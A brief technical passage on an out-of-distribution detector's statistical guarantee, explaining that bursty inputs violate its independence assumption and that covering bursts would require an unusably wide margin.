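The guarantee also assumes that scores in the window are independent draws from the current mixture. In about half of the tests, OOD inputs arrived in bursts, which broke this assumption, but the false-alarm rate still stayed below 10%. With 4,000 scores, a guarantee that covers bursts of up to 100 inputs would need a margin of about 40 percentage points, so the detector would never raise an alarm.
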